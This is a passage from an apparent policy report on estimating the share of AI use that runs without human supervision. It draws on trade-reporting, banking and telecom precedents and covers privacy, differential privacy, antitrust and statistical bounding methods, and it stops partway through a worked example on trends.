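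In Britain, trading venues such as stock exchanges file reports for some firms that don't have to report themselves, many of them foreign. The venues previously had to collect personal details about the traders who made each decision. The FCA found these details prone to error, because the venues don't directly oversee those traders, and worried that the requirement was keeping foreign firms away. Under the new rules, a venue can enter the code "NPEX" to show that a person made the decision, without naming them. If an algorithm made it, the venue must still identify the algorithm.

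The FCA has thus dropped the trader's identity from these reports but kept the distinction between person and program. An AI reporting scheme could do the same from the start, since estimating the automated share doesn't require knowing which employee approved a payment. The errors in venues' data are also a reason to ask the business that uses the AI whether a person or a program acted, because an AI provider knows even less about its customers' staff than an exchange knows about its members' traders.

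A common format is less useful if firms interpret its fields differently. All EU reports use the same machine-readable template, which Britain inherited. For one type of derivative based on share indices, firms gave the price in basis points (hundredths of a percent) in about 84 million British reports in 2024 and as a sum of money in about 37 million. Both kinds of entry were in the correct field. Firms' interpretations of "automated" would vary at least as much, since Anthropic and Google define it differently.

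The rules require firms to test their reporting and regularly compare their own trading records with samples that regulators send them. Where the regulator sends no samples, firms must compare their records with the reports they submitted. Regulators can also match reports about the same trade. In a British sample from the second quarter of 2025, 83% of the codes that venues assign to trades matched. A year later, after eight years of compulsory reporting, 87% did. The mismatches were concentrated in a subset of firms.

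Matching works for facts that both sides know, such as the price. The buyer doesn't know whether a person made the seller's decision, so nobody outside the seller's firm can confirm its label. Checking the label means examining the firm's own systems, which some firms understand better than others. An FCA review of algorithmic trading controls, as summarised by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, found that some firms relied on outdated self-assessments and some compliance teams had little technical understanding of the algorithms. The better firms kept detailed inventories of their algorithms, and some had outsiders check their assessments. An auditor of AI use would need a similar inventory of agents before testing whether any of them waits for approval.

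### Payments: totals are enough for statistics

Stein and colleagues note that Britain's Office for National Statistics receives payment data as totals. A statistical office can measure spending from the amounts for each period and type of business, whereas a regulator looking for insider trading needs to know who bought which shares and when. Totals are also far smaller than the underlying records and reveal much less about individual customers.

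AI providers could send similar totals, such as the number of payments, deletions and messages that agents made in each industry, broken down by type of oversight. They should send counts, because percentages from different companies can't simply be averaged. If one provider reports that 10% of a million actions were fully automated and another reports 50% of 10,000, the simple average is 30%, but the combined share is only 10.4%.

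Totals have a serious drawback for a new subject, whose definitions may still change. If the statistical office later decides that a two-second approval shouldn't count as supervision, it can't reclassify last year's actions. It also can't check whether a company classified them correctly. Payment totals are easier to trust because the payer, the shop and the bank can all verify a payment's amount and date, whereas supervision may leave no trace. For AI, totals would need to come with a small audited sample of individual records, kept long enough to be reclassified when definitions change.

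### Suspicious-activity reports count suspicion

Money-laundering rules require banks to identify all their customers and to report transactions they suspect involve criminal money. These two duties are easy to confuse when borrowing from the rules. Identifying customers produces a nearly complete list of them, which a statistician needs to draw a random sample. Reports of suspicious transactions go to a national financial intelligence unit and can start or support an investigation, but they can't show how common money laundering is.

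Suppose that banks handle *N* transactions, of which a fraction *p* involve criminal money. If they report a fraction *s* of the criminal transactions and a fraction *f* of the innocent ones, then

number of reports = *N* × [*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

The number of reports that banks file mostly reflects how cautious they are. Suppose that 0.1% of a million transactions involve money laundering (*p*), and that banks report 50% of those (*s*) and 1% of innocent transactions (*f*). They file about 10,500 reports. If money laundering doubles, the number rises by only 5%, to about 11,000. If the banks instead become more cautious and report 2% of innocent transactions, it rises by 95%, to about 20,500, even though the amount of laundering has not changed.

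Banks have good reason to over-report, since a regulator may fine them for missing a criminal but is unlikely to fine them for an unnecessary report. Over-reporting makes the reports less useful to investigators as well as to statisticians. In the example, extra caution halves the share of reports that concern real crime, from 4.8% to 2.4%, so investigators must read twice as many reports to find the same 500 cases.

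A rule that made AI companies report agents that seemed dangerously unsupervised would have the same defects. The count would rise after every scandal because companies would look harder, and it would miss routine overnight jobs that nobody considers dangerous. Such reports could still help an authority find particular agents to inspect, but they would not reliably measure the share of AI use that is fully automated.

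Fixed thresholds avoid some of this. American banks also have to report cash transactions above a set amount, long fixed at $10,000, whether or not anything looks wrong. That gives a fairly complete count of transactions above that amount, except that people split large sums into smaller ones to stay under it. A government could ask for a count of all payments above a given sum that an agent made without approval. It would have to treat linked payments as one, because otherwise an agent could pay a large bill in instalments without being counted.

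### Call records and the limits of keeping everything

Phone companies record which number called which, when and for how long, mainly for billing. Police value these records because they can show who was in contact with a suspect months earlier. Some governments therefore require communications companies to keep customers' records for a fixed time. Heim and colleagues cite this requirement as a precedent for their proposal on compute providers.

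The EU went furthest with a 2006 directive that required member states to make phone and internet companies keep such metadata, including location data but not the content of calls, for between six months and two years. In April 2014, the EU Court of Justice declared the directive invalid in a case brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and others. The court accepted fighting serious crime as a legitimate aim, but found that the directive applied to practically everyone, including people with no connection to crime, and set no adequate limits on which officials could see the data or for what purpose. It also noted that metadata, taken together, can reveal a great deal about a person's private life.

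A law that made AI providers keep metadata on every request in case someone later wanted to study automation would face much the same objection. It would also be unnecessary, because a statistician can choose a random sample in advance. The main argument for keeping records of every call was that the police couldn't know in advance whose calls would matter. A provider that handles a billion requests a quarter could keep a sample of 10,000, or one request in 100,000, and delete the rest on its usual schedule.

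Call records identify a phone line, but not who or what is using it. If a line makes 500 short calls an hour, a machine is probably dialing, but a line that makes five could be used by a person or by a program that phones patients about appointments. The same uncertainty affects attempts to infer automation from AI traffic.

### Caller authentication: a verified name is not a verified person

The United States has tried to label calls at their source to stop fraudsters from displaying false numbers. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company that originates a call attaches a digital signature with one of three attestation levels. The company that receives the call checks the signature.

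| Level | What the phone company vouches for | An invented caller |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has the right to use the number | A clinic's automated reminder system |
| B | It knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number | An employee dialling by hand from an office |
| C | Only where the call entered its network | A woman phoning her brother from abroad |

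In these examples, the automated call gets the highest level and one of the human calls gets the lowest. An analyst who counted C-level calls as automated would be measuring something closer to the number of foreign calls. The signatures help investigators trace a call to the company that let it onto the network, but they don't show whether a machine is calling, and a determined robocaller can get A-level signatures by renting real numbers.

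Web Bot Auth, the signing scheme for AI agents that visit websites, has the same limitation. Either system could include a field for human involvement, but the phone company, which signs the call, doesn't know whether a person dialled. The caller would have to supply that information, and a robocaller has no reason to report it honestly.

### What to copy for AI

The most important feature to copy is a label applied at source by the party that knows whether a person was involved. For an AI agent, that is usually the business running it, and its software could attach the label automatically. When an agent sends a payment, the software has a record of whether it waited for an approval, how long the approval took and whether an employee had the session open. It could mark the payment "approved", "watched", "neither" or "unknown", and add a code for the version of the agent. The label suits actions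 with a definite effect, such as payments, deletions and messages, which resemble trades. It works much less well for a chat about a draft letter, because the person reviews the draft by reading it, outside the software.

Audit comes next, because the other party to a transaction can't contradict a false label. A trading firm that misreports can lose its licence, but most companies that use AI agents don't have one, so an AI scheme would have to rely more on random inspections. A common format is easier to achieve, but it has to include worked examples for mixed cases, such as an employee who approves a batch of 50 payments with one click. Otherwise companies will make up their own rules, as trading firms do for shared decisions.

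Limiting the purpose of the data is harder, because using each piece for several purposes, as the FCA wants to do, saves firms from reporting it twice. That works for trading partly because algorithmic trading is legal and ordinary, so a firm admits no wrongdoing by entering an algorithm's code. A hospital or bank that reports "neither" for an AI decision may be admitting that it broke its own policy or the law. If the same record can lead to a fine, it has a strong reason to choose "unknown" instead. A statistical office that promised to use the answers only for statistics would probably get more honest ones. Regulators that needed evidence against a particular company could demand its logs separately.

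## Privacy and competition limits on usage data

Even if a statistical office promises to use AI companies' records only for statistics, it will face objections that the records describe people with a legal right to privacy and contain commercial secrets that competitors would like to see. These objections don't rule out an estimate of fully automated use, but several common privacy protections hide unattended use more than supervised use, so they tend to make the estimate too low.

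### What the logs contain and who may reuse them

When an agent handles an insurance claim, its log may contain the claimant's name, address and bank details, along with the insurer's instructions for spotting fraud. Anthropic found agents in its API traffic that were retrieving patients' medical records. A coding agent's log can include unreleased source code or a password that someone left in a file. Metadata can be revealing too. If a law firm's staff start sending requests at 2 a.m., an outsider might guess that a large deal is close.

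In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people in these records. Contracts and trade-secret law are the main protection for companies' secrets. Anthropic considers both personal privacy and company secrets when it shares usage data with outside researchers, and the harms it lists include revealing the unannounced product plans of a recognisable company.

Since providers collect logs for other reasons, using them to study supervision is a new purpose. Under the GDPR, a company must normally check that a new purpose is compatible with the original one, but research and statistics are presumed compatible. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains in its short guide *Scientific research* (2026) that the company still needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, and safeguards, such as replacing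 names with codes.

The guide lists six signs of genuine research, including a systematic method, independence and results that others can verify. It contrasts research that adds to society's knowledge with "purely an internal data analytics exercise". According to *The European Data Protection Board releases new guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, profit-making research can count, so a provider's own study could qualify. Analytics done only for marketing can't qualify. A provider that publishes its labelling prompts and error rates therefore has a better case than one that counts unattended jobs to help its sales team.

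Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, but anonymising personal data is itself processing, so a company needs a legal basis for it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set three tests. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific and meaningful about that person. Totals usually pass more easily than individual records, but they can fail. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company's six engineers earn a total of €550,000, and a team of five of them earns €480,000. Anyone with both totals can calculate that the sixth earns €70,000.

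When a business customer such as an insurer sends claims to a model, it usually decides why and how to use the data, and the AI provider acts on its behalf. The EDPB judges whether such data is personal from the customer's position. If the insurer can identify the claimants, the records are personal data for the provider too, even if the provider doesn't know who the claimants are. The provider would therefore normally need the insurer's permission to use the records in its own study, even after removing the names.

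Usage records may be anonymous for an independent research institute while remaining personal data for the company that sent them, if the institute decides for itself how to use the records and has no realistic way to identify anyone. A statistical office could also benefit from this, but it would have to consider its legal powers to obtain other information. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but the EDPB wants it only as a supplement to technical protection.

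These rules may still change. The anonymisation guidelines are a draft, and the consultation on them ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The EU is also revising the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments agreed in October to keep the current definition of personal data, but they still have to negotiate the final law.

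### Customers whose text nobody keeps

Many business customers have contracts under which the provider deletes prompts and replies immediately. This protects confidential data but excludes those customers from any study of stored text. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's analysis tool, left out Claude.ai customers on team, enterprise and zero-retention plans. Chan and colleagues point out that a company may also choose not to store inputs out of respect for its users' privacy.

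The more usage a provider can't examine, the less precise its estimate can be. On OpenRouter, accounts that require zero data retention make up 22% of spending. Suppose a provider has the same mix, can't examine those accounts, and finds that 30% of the remaining spending is on unattended use. The overall share could be anywhere from 23%, if none of the hidden use is unattended, to 45%, if all of it is. A larger sample of the visible customers wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the 22% of spending that the provider can't examine.

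A provider could label a sample of requests before deleting them. While the text was still in memory, a classifier would label each request as supervised or unsupervised, and the provider would keep only the counts. Some cloud companies have checked unlogged traffic for abuse in a similar way. A small sample is enough, so the labeling would take little extra computing. The bigger drawback is that nobody could check the labels afterwards or redo them when the definition changed, and some contracts might forbid even this brief labeling. The provider could also ask its customers, who often keep their own logs.

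Logs that users donate don't fill the gap, because they probably under-represent unattended use. Suppose that 20% of all sessions run unattended, and that people donate 5% of supervised sessions but only 1% of unattended ones. Unattended sessions would then make up

(0.20 × 1%) ÷ (0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 5%) ≈ 5%

of the donated logs. Collecting ten times as many donations would give the same wrong answer with more apparent precision.

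Donated logs can also mislead researchers who use them to test their methods. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside teams tested their questions on WildChat conversations, many of which are casual or creative. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. The team that studied coding also had a self-selected sample of Claude data, because it came only from consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

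### Why minimum group sizes hide unusual agents

Anthropic and Google both drop small groups from their published data to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. In its study of agents, Anthropic excluded groups with too few tool calls or too few customers, and it warns that tasks performed by only a few customers won't appear.

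Rare uses of AI probably include some of the most autonomous systems. A hospital group that has built its own agent to sort referrals overnight may be the only customer doing so, while thousands of firms use AI to draft emails. No published study compares automation in common and rare uses, but companies have more reason to build a custom system for work they intend to run without staff.

Suppose a sample contains 100,000 requests. Common uses account for 90,000 of them, and 5% of those are unattended. Rare uses account for the other 10,000, and 60% of those are unattended. The true unattended share is 10.5%, but if the provider drops the rare uses before calculating the share, it will report 5%.

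The provider can easily avoid this error by calculating the overall share before dropping the small groups. It can also combine the dropped groups into one category and publish that category's automated share. Readers would then see that the rare uses were mostly automated without learning what they were.

The combined category must contain several groups, or it reveals the one the provider meant to hide. Anthropic describes a similar problem. If 70% of 100 conversations are rated "low" on frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining conversation must be "high". Statistical offices deal with this by withholding a second figure, which removes more detail.

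Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from the data it planned to release. The team identified nobody, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated phrases from the software. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which should make particular tools harder to recognise but will also hide more of the specialised agents that analysts want to know about.

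### Differential privacy in numbers

Minimum group sizes offer no mathematical guarantee, since their safety depends on what else an attacker knows. Differential privacy does offer one. It adds random noise to a published figure so that the result would be almost as likely if any one customer's data were missing. A number called ε (epsilon) sets how close "almost" is. For any possible result,

probability with the customer ≤ e^ε × probability without the customer,

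and the same holds the other way round. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including a customer can change the probability of any result by at most about 11%. Smaller values give stronger protection.

A common method for counts draws the noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The distribution's scale is the most that one customer can add to the count, divided by ε, and its standard deviation is about 1.41 times the scale. If each customer can add at most one, the scale at ε = 0.1 is 10 and the standard deviation is about 14.

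| What the provider counts | Most that one customer can add | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 customers | 1 | 14 | 0.01% |
| 40 customers | 1 | 14 | 35% |
| 100,000 tool calls | 1,000 | 14,000 | 14% |
| 10 million tool calls | 1,000 | 14,000 | 0.14% |

The noise is trivial for a national count of customers with unattended agents. But for a rare use with 40 customers, the published figure would fall between about 10 and 70 in 95% of cases, which is too imprecise to be much use. Counts of tool calls need more noise than counts of customers because one customer can make many calls. If each customer can add up to 1,000 calls to the count, the noise must be 1,000 times as large.

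The usual remedy is to cap how much each customer can contribute, but a cap can badly distort the measured share of automated use. Suppose 990 small customers make 20 calls each, of which 10% are unattended, and ten large customers make 10,000 calls each, of which 90% are unattended. The true unattended share is 77%. A cap of 50 calls per customer reduces the standard deviation of the noise from about 141,000 calls to about 700, but it also reduces the measured share to 12%, because it excludes most of the large customers' calls. Weighting those customers back up to their original volume would increase the noise again.

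A provider could instead choose a larger ε. At ε = 1, the noise is a tenth as large, but including one customer can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, so the protection is much weaker. The provider could also count customers with at least one unattended process. This needs very little noise but doesn't measure the share of calls that are unattended. Merging industries produces larger counts but less detail.

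Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee, because the ε values add up. If an office allows a total of 0.1 for the year and publishes every quarter, each release gets 0.025, and the standard deviation of the noise in a customer count rises from 14 to about 57. Splitting the count by industry doesn't use up more of the allowance if each customer belongs to only one industry, but the same amount of noise is added to smaller counts.

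Differential privacy can also protect descriptions of what people do with AI. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that applies it at every step, from grouping conversations to choosing which keywords to report. In the researchers' tests, the system protected privacy better than a pipeline modelled on Clio and still produced meaningful summaries. Differential privacy doesn't solve the problem of rare agents, though. A category that only a few customers use would reveal their presence by appearing in the results, so a differentially private system has to leave most such categories out.

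### What a competitor or investor could learn

If a provider published the unattended share of its insurance customers' requests, and that share rose from 20% to 60% in a year, a rival would learn that insurers now trust agents to work alone. It could then build a product for them without paying for its own market research. The rival would also learn that many of those customers might be easy to win, because an insurer can often switch an overnight API job to a cheaper model after some testing, but has to retrain its staff to switch chat products.

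Investors could use the same figure to forecast revenue. Unattended jobs tend to use many tokens and can run through the weekend, so a rising share of these jobs might suggest fast growth. The rise might also worry investors if most of the growth came from a few large jobs that could move to a competitor.

Counts reveal more about a company's sales than percentages do. A company that reports 600 million unattended requests out of a billion from insurers discloses how much insurers buy, which a 60% share alone would not show. A statistical office needs the counts to combine companies' figures correctly, so it has to collect information that is more sensitive than what it publishes.

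Publishing usage data can also expose a provider's customers. If one railway sends 95% of a provider's rail traffic, the provider's figure for the rail industry is nearly a figure for that railway alone. The railway's competitors, unions and passengers could learn from it how much the railway relies on unsupervised AI.

### When sharing data breaks antitrust law

Antitrust authorities worry about competitors exchanging usage data even if they have not agreed on prices. Suppose three providers show one another their sales to each industry every month. If one cuts its price to win insurers, the others will notice the lost sales within weeks and match the cut. The first provider gains little and may not cut prices next time, so customers pay more than they otherwise would.

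American antitrust authorities used to have a "safety zone" for information exchanges between competitors that they would not normally challenge. They introduced it for health care in the 1990s, and the Justice Department later applied it in other industries, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Senior DOJ Antitrust Official Announces Withdrawal of Information Exchange Guidelines*. The table applies the safety zone's conditions, as listed in Hunton Andrews Kurth's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements Including Guidance on Information Sharing Among Competitors*, to an exchange of figures on unattended AI use.

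| Condition | Could AI providers meet it? |
|---|---|
| A third party, such as a trade association, manages the exchange | Yes, by hiring an auditor |
| The data are more than three months old | Yes, but the figures would date quickly |
| At least five companies contribute to each statistic | Perhaps for a whole country, less often for one industry |
| No company accounts for more than 25% of a statistic by weight | Not if one provider handles more than a quarter of the use |
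| Nobody can work out another company's data | Only with enough contributors of similar size |

The 25% limit is the hardest to meet in a market with a few large providers. Suppose five providers handle 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of a country's AI use. They already cover the whole market, so they can't dilute the largest provider's share by adding contributors. If their unattended shares are 50%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% in the same order, the true combined share is 32%. They could meet the limit by giving each company's percentage an equal weight of 20%, but the result would be only 23%.

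Meeting the conditions no longer gives companies this protection. The Justice Department withdrew the policy on 3 February 2023, according to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ Withdraws "Safety Zones" for Information Exchanges*. The Federal Trade Commission followed, which left the agencies' enforcement policy unclear, according to JD Supra's *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies*. Exchanges can still be legal. American courts generally weigh an exchange's effects on competition, unless it forms part of a price-fixing agreement.

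The Justice Department's reasons apply directly to AI providers. McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* summarises a speech that a senior official, Doha Mekki, gave the day before the withdrawal. She argued that an exchange run by a third party can harm competition just as much, and that algorithms have made older data more valuable. Five contributors may also be too few, especially if together they hold a large share of the market, and the five providers in the example hold all of it.

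The EU has no equivalent safety zone. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the legal risk of exchanging data depends on how sensitive, detailed and old the data are, how often companies exchange them, and whether they are public. The guidelines treat exchanges as riskier in markets with few companies. Sharing plans for future prices can be illegal without proof of its effects, while sharing totals that conceal each company's figures is much less likely to break competition law.

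Sharing past sales data can breach competition law even when no prices are included. In 1992, the European Commission prohibited eight tractor suppliers, which together held nearly 90% of the British market, from exchanging detailed registration records that showed how much each had sold. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 1998. A provider's count of unattended requests by industry is more like those records than a price list, so large AI companies would be unwise to exchange such counts directly.

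When the law requires a company to send data to a statistical office, the company isn't sharing that data with its rivals. The office still has to be careful about what it publishes, because a table that let each provider work out the others' sales could weaken competition, as direct sharing can.

### Adding three secrets

Cryptography lets companies calculate a total without showing anyone their individual figures. The simplest method is a secure sum. Suppose providers A, B and C recorded 120, 300 and 80 million unattended actions in a quarter. They agree to keep only the remainder after dividing each result by 1,000, a number larger than any total they expect.

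Each provider splits its figure into three parts. It chooses two at random between 0 and 999 and sets the third so that all three add up to its figure, ignoring whole thousands. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two providers.

| | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C | Sum, ignoring whole thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 512 | 871 | 737 | 120 |
| B's figure | 45 | 690 | 565 | 300 |
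| C's figure | 934 | 208 | 938 | 80 |
| Sum, ignoring whole thousands | 491 | 769 | 240 | 500 |

Each provider then adds up the parts it holds and announces the sum. A announces 491, B 769 and C 240. These add up to 1,500, or 500 after dropping the thousand, the correct total in millions. The parts A received, 45 and 934, look like random numbers, and A cannot work out B's or C's figure from them alone. To get the automated share, the providers repeat the procedure for all actions and divide the first total by the second.

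Providers can learn something about each other's figures from the total. A can subtract its own 120 from 500 and learn that B and C recorded 380 between them. If A already knows that C is small, it can estimate B's figure fairly well. If A and B share their figures, they can work out C's exactly. With more providers, each one learns only the sum of a larger group, but encryption cannot stop a company from subtracting its own number from a published total.

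A secure sum also can't detect a false figure. If C enters 30 instead of 80, the total comes to 450 and every step looks correct. C can add back the missing 50 to get the true total, while its rivals rely on the wrong one.

The main disadvantage of a statistical office is that it would see each company's figure, so a single leak could expose them all. But it could compare each figure with the previous quarter's, ask about a sudden fall and send an auditor. It could also decide whether a total was safe to publish. Statistical offices often withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure too closely. In the example, A's best guess for B would be 380, which is 27% too high. If C had recorded only 20, A's guess would be 320, less than 7% too high, and an office that required an error of at least 10% would withhold the total.

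The two approaches can be combined. Each provider could split its figure into two random parts and send one to the statistical office and the other to the privacy regulator. The two bodies could then compute the total without either seeing any company's figure, and auditors would check the inputs at the companies. Splitting the figures would reduce the damage from a leak at one office, but would make ordinary statistical work, such as correcting a mistake in one company's report, much harder. For a first survey, a statistical office with a legal duty of confidentiality seems the better choice, because false or inconsistent answers are likely to be a bigger problem than leaks.

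### How much should companies have to disclose?

Companies have good reasons to keep some of these data secret. Business customers may leave if they think a provider is revealing how they operate, and a provider that has spent years finding profitable uses for agents doesn't want rivals to copy them. Providers may also fear that people will misread accurate figures. For example, a report that 60% of hospital requests run without a person could cause alarm even if doctors review most of the results in another system.

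The case for secrecy is much weaker for a company's overall automated share. Anthropic has published such figures several times, and OpenAI has published detailed data on how people use its coding agent. If companies can release these numbers voluntarily, it's hard to argue that releasing them on a schedule would do serious commercial harm. The case for secrecy is stronger for a single provider's industry-level count.

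Disclosure can also help competition. Stein and colleagues suggest that limited publication may encourage competition that creates wealth. A large provider can see from its own logs which industries are adopting agents, while a new company has to guess. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Enforcement Policy on Provider Participation in Exchanges of Price and Cost Information*, since withdrawn, similarly argued that price surveys could help health care providers compete on price and help buyers make better decisions. Published automation shares could help a hospital judge a supplier's claim that "everyone runs this unattended."

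Anthropic argues that understanding AI's effects is too big a job for AI companies alone, because their studies often address the companies' own questions rather than those of outsiders. Its pilot showed that outside research is possible without releasing conversations, but privacy and legal reviews made the work slow and expensive.

Public safety may require more detail than competition law would let rivals share. Chan and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may have the same weaknesses. If half of a country's hospitals ran unattended agents on one provider's model, a single fault could affect all of them. A national average would hide this risk, as would an average that combined enough providers to be safe to share with rivals. Someone therefore needs to see the figures for each provider and industry, even if the public can't.

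That could be a regulator with a duty of confidentiality, but complete secrecy is also risky. Stein and colleagues note that commercial activity and public safety have come into conflict where governments promised companies full confidentiality for this kind of monitoring. A law could reduce this risk by stating in advance what the regulator must make public. For example, it could require a warning whenever more than a set share of an essential service ran unattended on one model, whether or not the provider agreed.

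## Combining partial sources into one estimate

An analyst with figures from several companies must combine them into one figure for a country. The companies count different things, several may count the same request, and none has records of everything. The example below estimates the fully automated share of requests to language models in an invented country over one quarter. Requests are the most practical unit because providers, clouds and routers can all count them, although counting requests gives agents a lot of weight.

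### Counting each request once

The first step is to list who keeps which records. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a guide to measuring companies' emissions, sorts corporate AI use into five channels, including hosted chat products, APIs that customers call directly and APIs they reach through a cloud company. An analyst can use such a list to ask each channel's record-keepers for a total.

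In the invented country, five sources provide data. The chat providers report 24 million conversations, or 120 million requests at five requests per conversation. A router reports 1.2 trillion tokens, or 60 million requests at an average of 20,000 tokens per request. The other three sources already report requests. All figures in the table are in millions.

| Source | Requests reported | Duplicates | Requests left | Fully automated |
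|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat products | 120 | 0 | 120 | 3 |
| Providers' own APIs | 300 | 0 | 300 | 117 |
| Cloud service | 150 | 0 | 150 | 54 |
| Router | 60 | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| Customer-service application | 90 | 72 | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 720 | 120 | 600 | 180 |

The duplicates arise because one request can pass through several companies. The application may send a customer's question to the router, which forwards it to the cloud to run on a provider's model. Three companies record it, or four if the provider also reports use of its models on the cloud. The simplest rule is to count each request only where the model runs. The router adds only the 12 million requests it sent to small providers that didn't report, and the application adds only the 18 million it handled on its own servers.

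Duplicates can distort the automated share as well as the total, because agent traffic may pass through more intermediaries than chat traffic does. If 70% of the 120 million duplicates were automated, leaving them in would raise the automated share from 30% to about 37%.

A router records where it sent each request, so its totals by destination are enough to remove most duplicates. For an application, the analyst has to subtract the requests it sent to the model rather than the questions it received, because one customer question may trigger five requests. Retries can also distort the count, since a router that gets no answer from one provider may send the same request to another.

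Matching individual records is more precise, but only if they share an identifier. The best evidence comes from *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which tests capture-recapture on the logs of AI agents. This method uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate what all of them missed. Suppose one log has 500 actions, another has 600, and 400 appear in both. The second log contains 80% of the first log's actions, so it probably contains about 80% of all actions, which puts the total at about 750. The two logs together contain 700 different actions, so about 50 are in neither.

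In trials with simulated losses from three logs, Theodoro's 95% interval contained the true count about 95% of the time when records had exact identifiers. When records were matched by what each action did, the figure was 89% for office tasks and 40% for infrastructure tasks, because different actions can have the same effect. Duplicating 5% of the lines in all three logs cut the share of intervals containing the true count to 9%, and nothing in the output showed a problem. Companies that report AI use should therefore pass one identifier along with each request, and analysts who can't get identifiers are better off using totals by destination than guessed matches.

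Capture-recapture might help estimate how many requests two overlapping sources missed, but it can't count requests to models that companies run on their own hardware, because those requests can't appear in any supplier's log.

### How far the unseen use could move the result

Three kinds of use are usually missing from the sources. In the example they come to 400 million requests: 200 million to open-weight models that companies run themselves, 150 million from customers whose text nobody keeps, and 50 million from AI companies' own staff and systems. Providers can count the second group's requests from metadata but can't classify them. The other two numbers are rough estimates, perhaps from a survey of the servers that businesses use for AI. This brings the country's total to 1 billion requests, of which the sources cover 60%.

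Let *c* be the fraction of use that the sources cover, *a* the automated share they find, and *u* the automated share of everything else. Then

true share = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *u*.

With *c* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.3, the true share is 0.18 + 0.4 × *u*. The value of *u* is unknown but must be between 0 and 1, so the true share is between 18% and 58%. In general, the limits are *ca* and *ca* + 1 − *c*, so the range is as wide as the missing fraction, here 40 percentage points. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, derives the same limits for surveys with missing answers.

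Even a range as wide as 18% to 58% is enough to reject a claim that three quarters of the country's AI use is fully automated, or that hardly any is. Still, statisticians have objected that such ranges are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing answers in 1954 and later played it down for that reason.

Wide ranges also show how much a precise figure depends on assumptions. The US Census Bureau's survey found that 18% of firms used AI, but only about 10 to 15% of the firms it contacts reply, according to Goldschlag in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. With a 15% reply rate, and ignoring the survey's weights, the true share could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the other firms used AI, to 88%, if all of them did. The published 18% relies on the assumption that firms that didn't reply are much like similar firms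 that did. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, describes this assumption as standard practice for official statistics and reviews methods for reporting intervals that don't rely on it.

The coverage figure also needs a range. If companies sent 600 million requests to their own models instead of 200 million, the country's total would be 1,400 million, coverage would fall to 43%, and the estimate's range would widen to 13–70%. No country has a good count of these requests, so an analyst should show the result for at least two totals.

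### Stating an assumption about unseen use

The easiest way to get a single number is to assume that unseen use is automated at the same rate as observed use, which gives 30%. Manski considers such assumptions rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. For example, in February 2026, 48% of the businesses that use Ramp, an expense-management company, were paying for AI, while about 18% of firms in the Census survey said they used it, by Goldschlag's figures. The two measures differ somewhat, but anyone who assumed that other American firms resembled Ramp's customers would probably have greatly overestimated adoption.

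It is better to give each unseen group its own range and a reason for it. The ranges below are judgements about the invented country.

| Unseen use | Requests (millions) | Assumed automated share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that companies run themselves | 200 | 30–90% | Bulk processing makes the hardware worth buying, but people also chat with these models |
| Customers whose text nobody keeps | 150 | 20–60% | Banks and law firms process many documents but often require review |
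| AI companies' own use | 50 | 20–100% | Staff run many agents at once but may check the results before using them |

These assumptions add between 100 and 320 million automated requests to the 180 million already found, so the range narrows to 28–50%.

The range in the last row is very wide because the little evidence available is hard to convert into an estimate. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even if employees had spent all their time watching one agent at a time, they would have seen only a sixth of that work as it happened. They may have reviewed the results later, but the ratio of hours doesn't measure that.

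The analyst should publish the assumptions with the result, for example, "Between 28% and 50% of requests were fully automated if our ranges for the three unseen groups are right, and between 18% and 58% even if those ranges are wrong." Stronger assumptions give a more precise but less credible answer, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Publishing the table also lets readers substitute their own numbers. Someone who thinks up to 90% of the second group's requests could be automated would raise the top of the range from 50% to 54.5%.

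A separate source can narrow the range, even if it's imprecise. Suppose a survey of businesses, weighted by their requests, puts the national share between 40% and 90%. If that range and the earlier range of 28–50% are both right, the true share is between 40% and 50%. The survey's range is more than twice as wide as the earlier one, but it rules out values below 40%. Both sources have to measure the same thing, so a survey of the share of firms, rather than of requests, couldn't be used this way. If the two ranges didn't overlap, at least one of the assumptions behind them would be false.

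### Changes that look like trends

Once an analyst has two quarters of data, people will want to know whether automation is rising. Suppose that 40% of chat requests and 75% of API requests count as automated, and that chat makes up 80% of use in the first quarter and 50% in the second. The total rises from

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 75% = 47%

to

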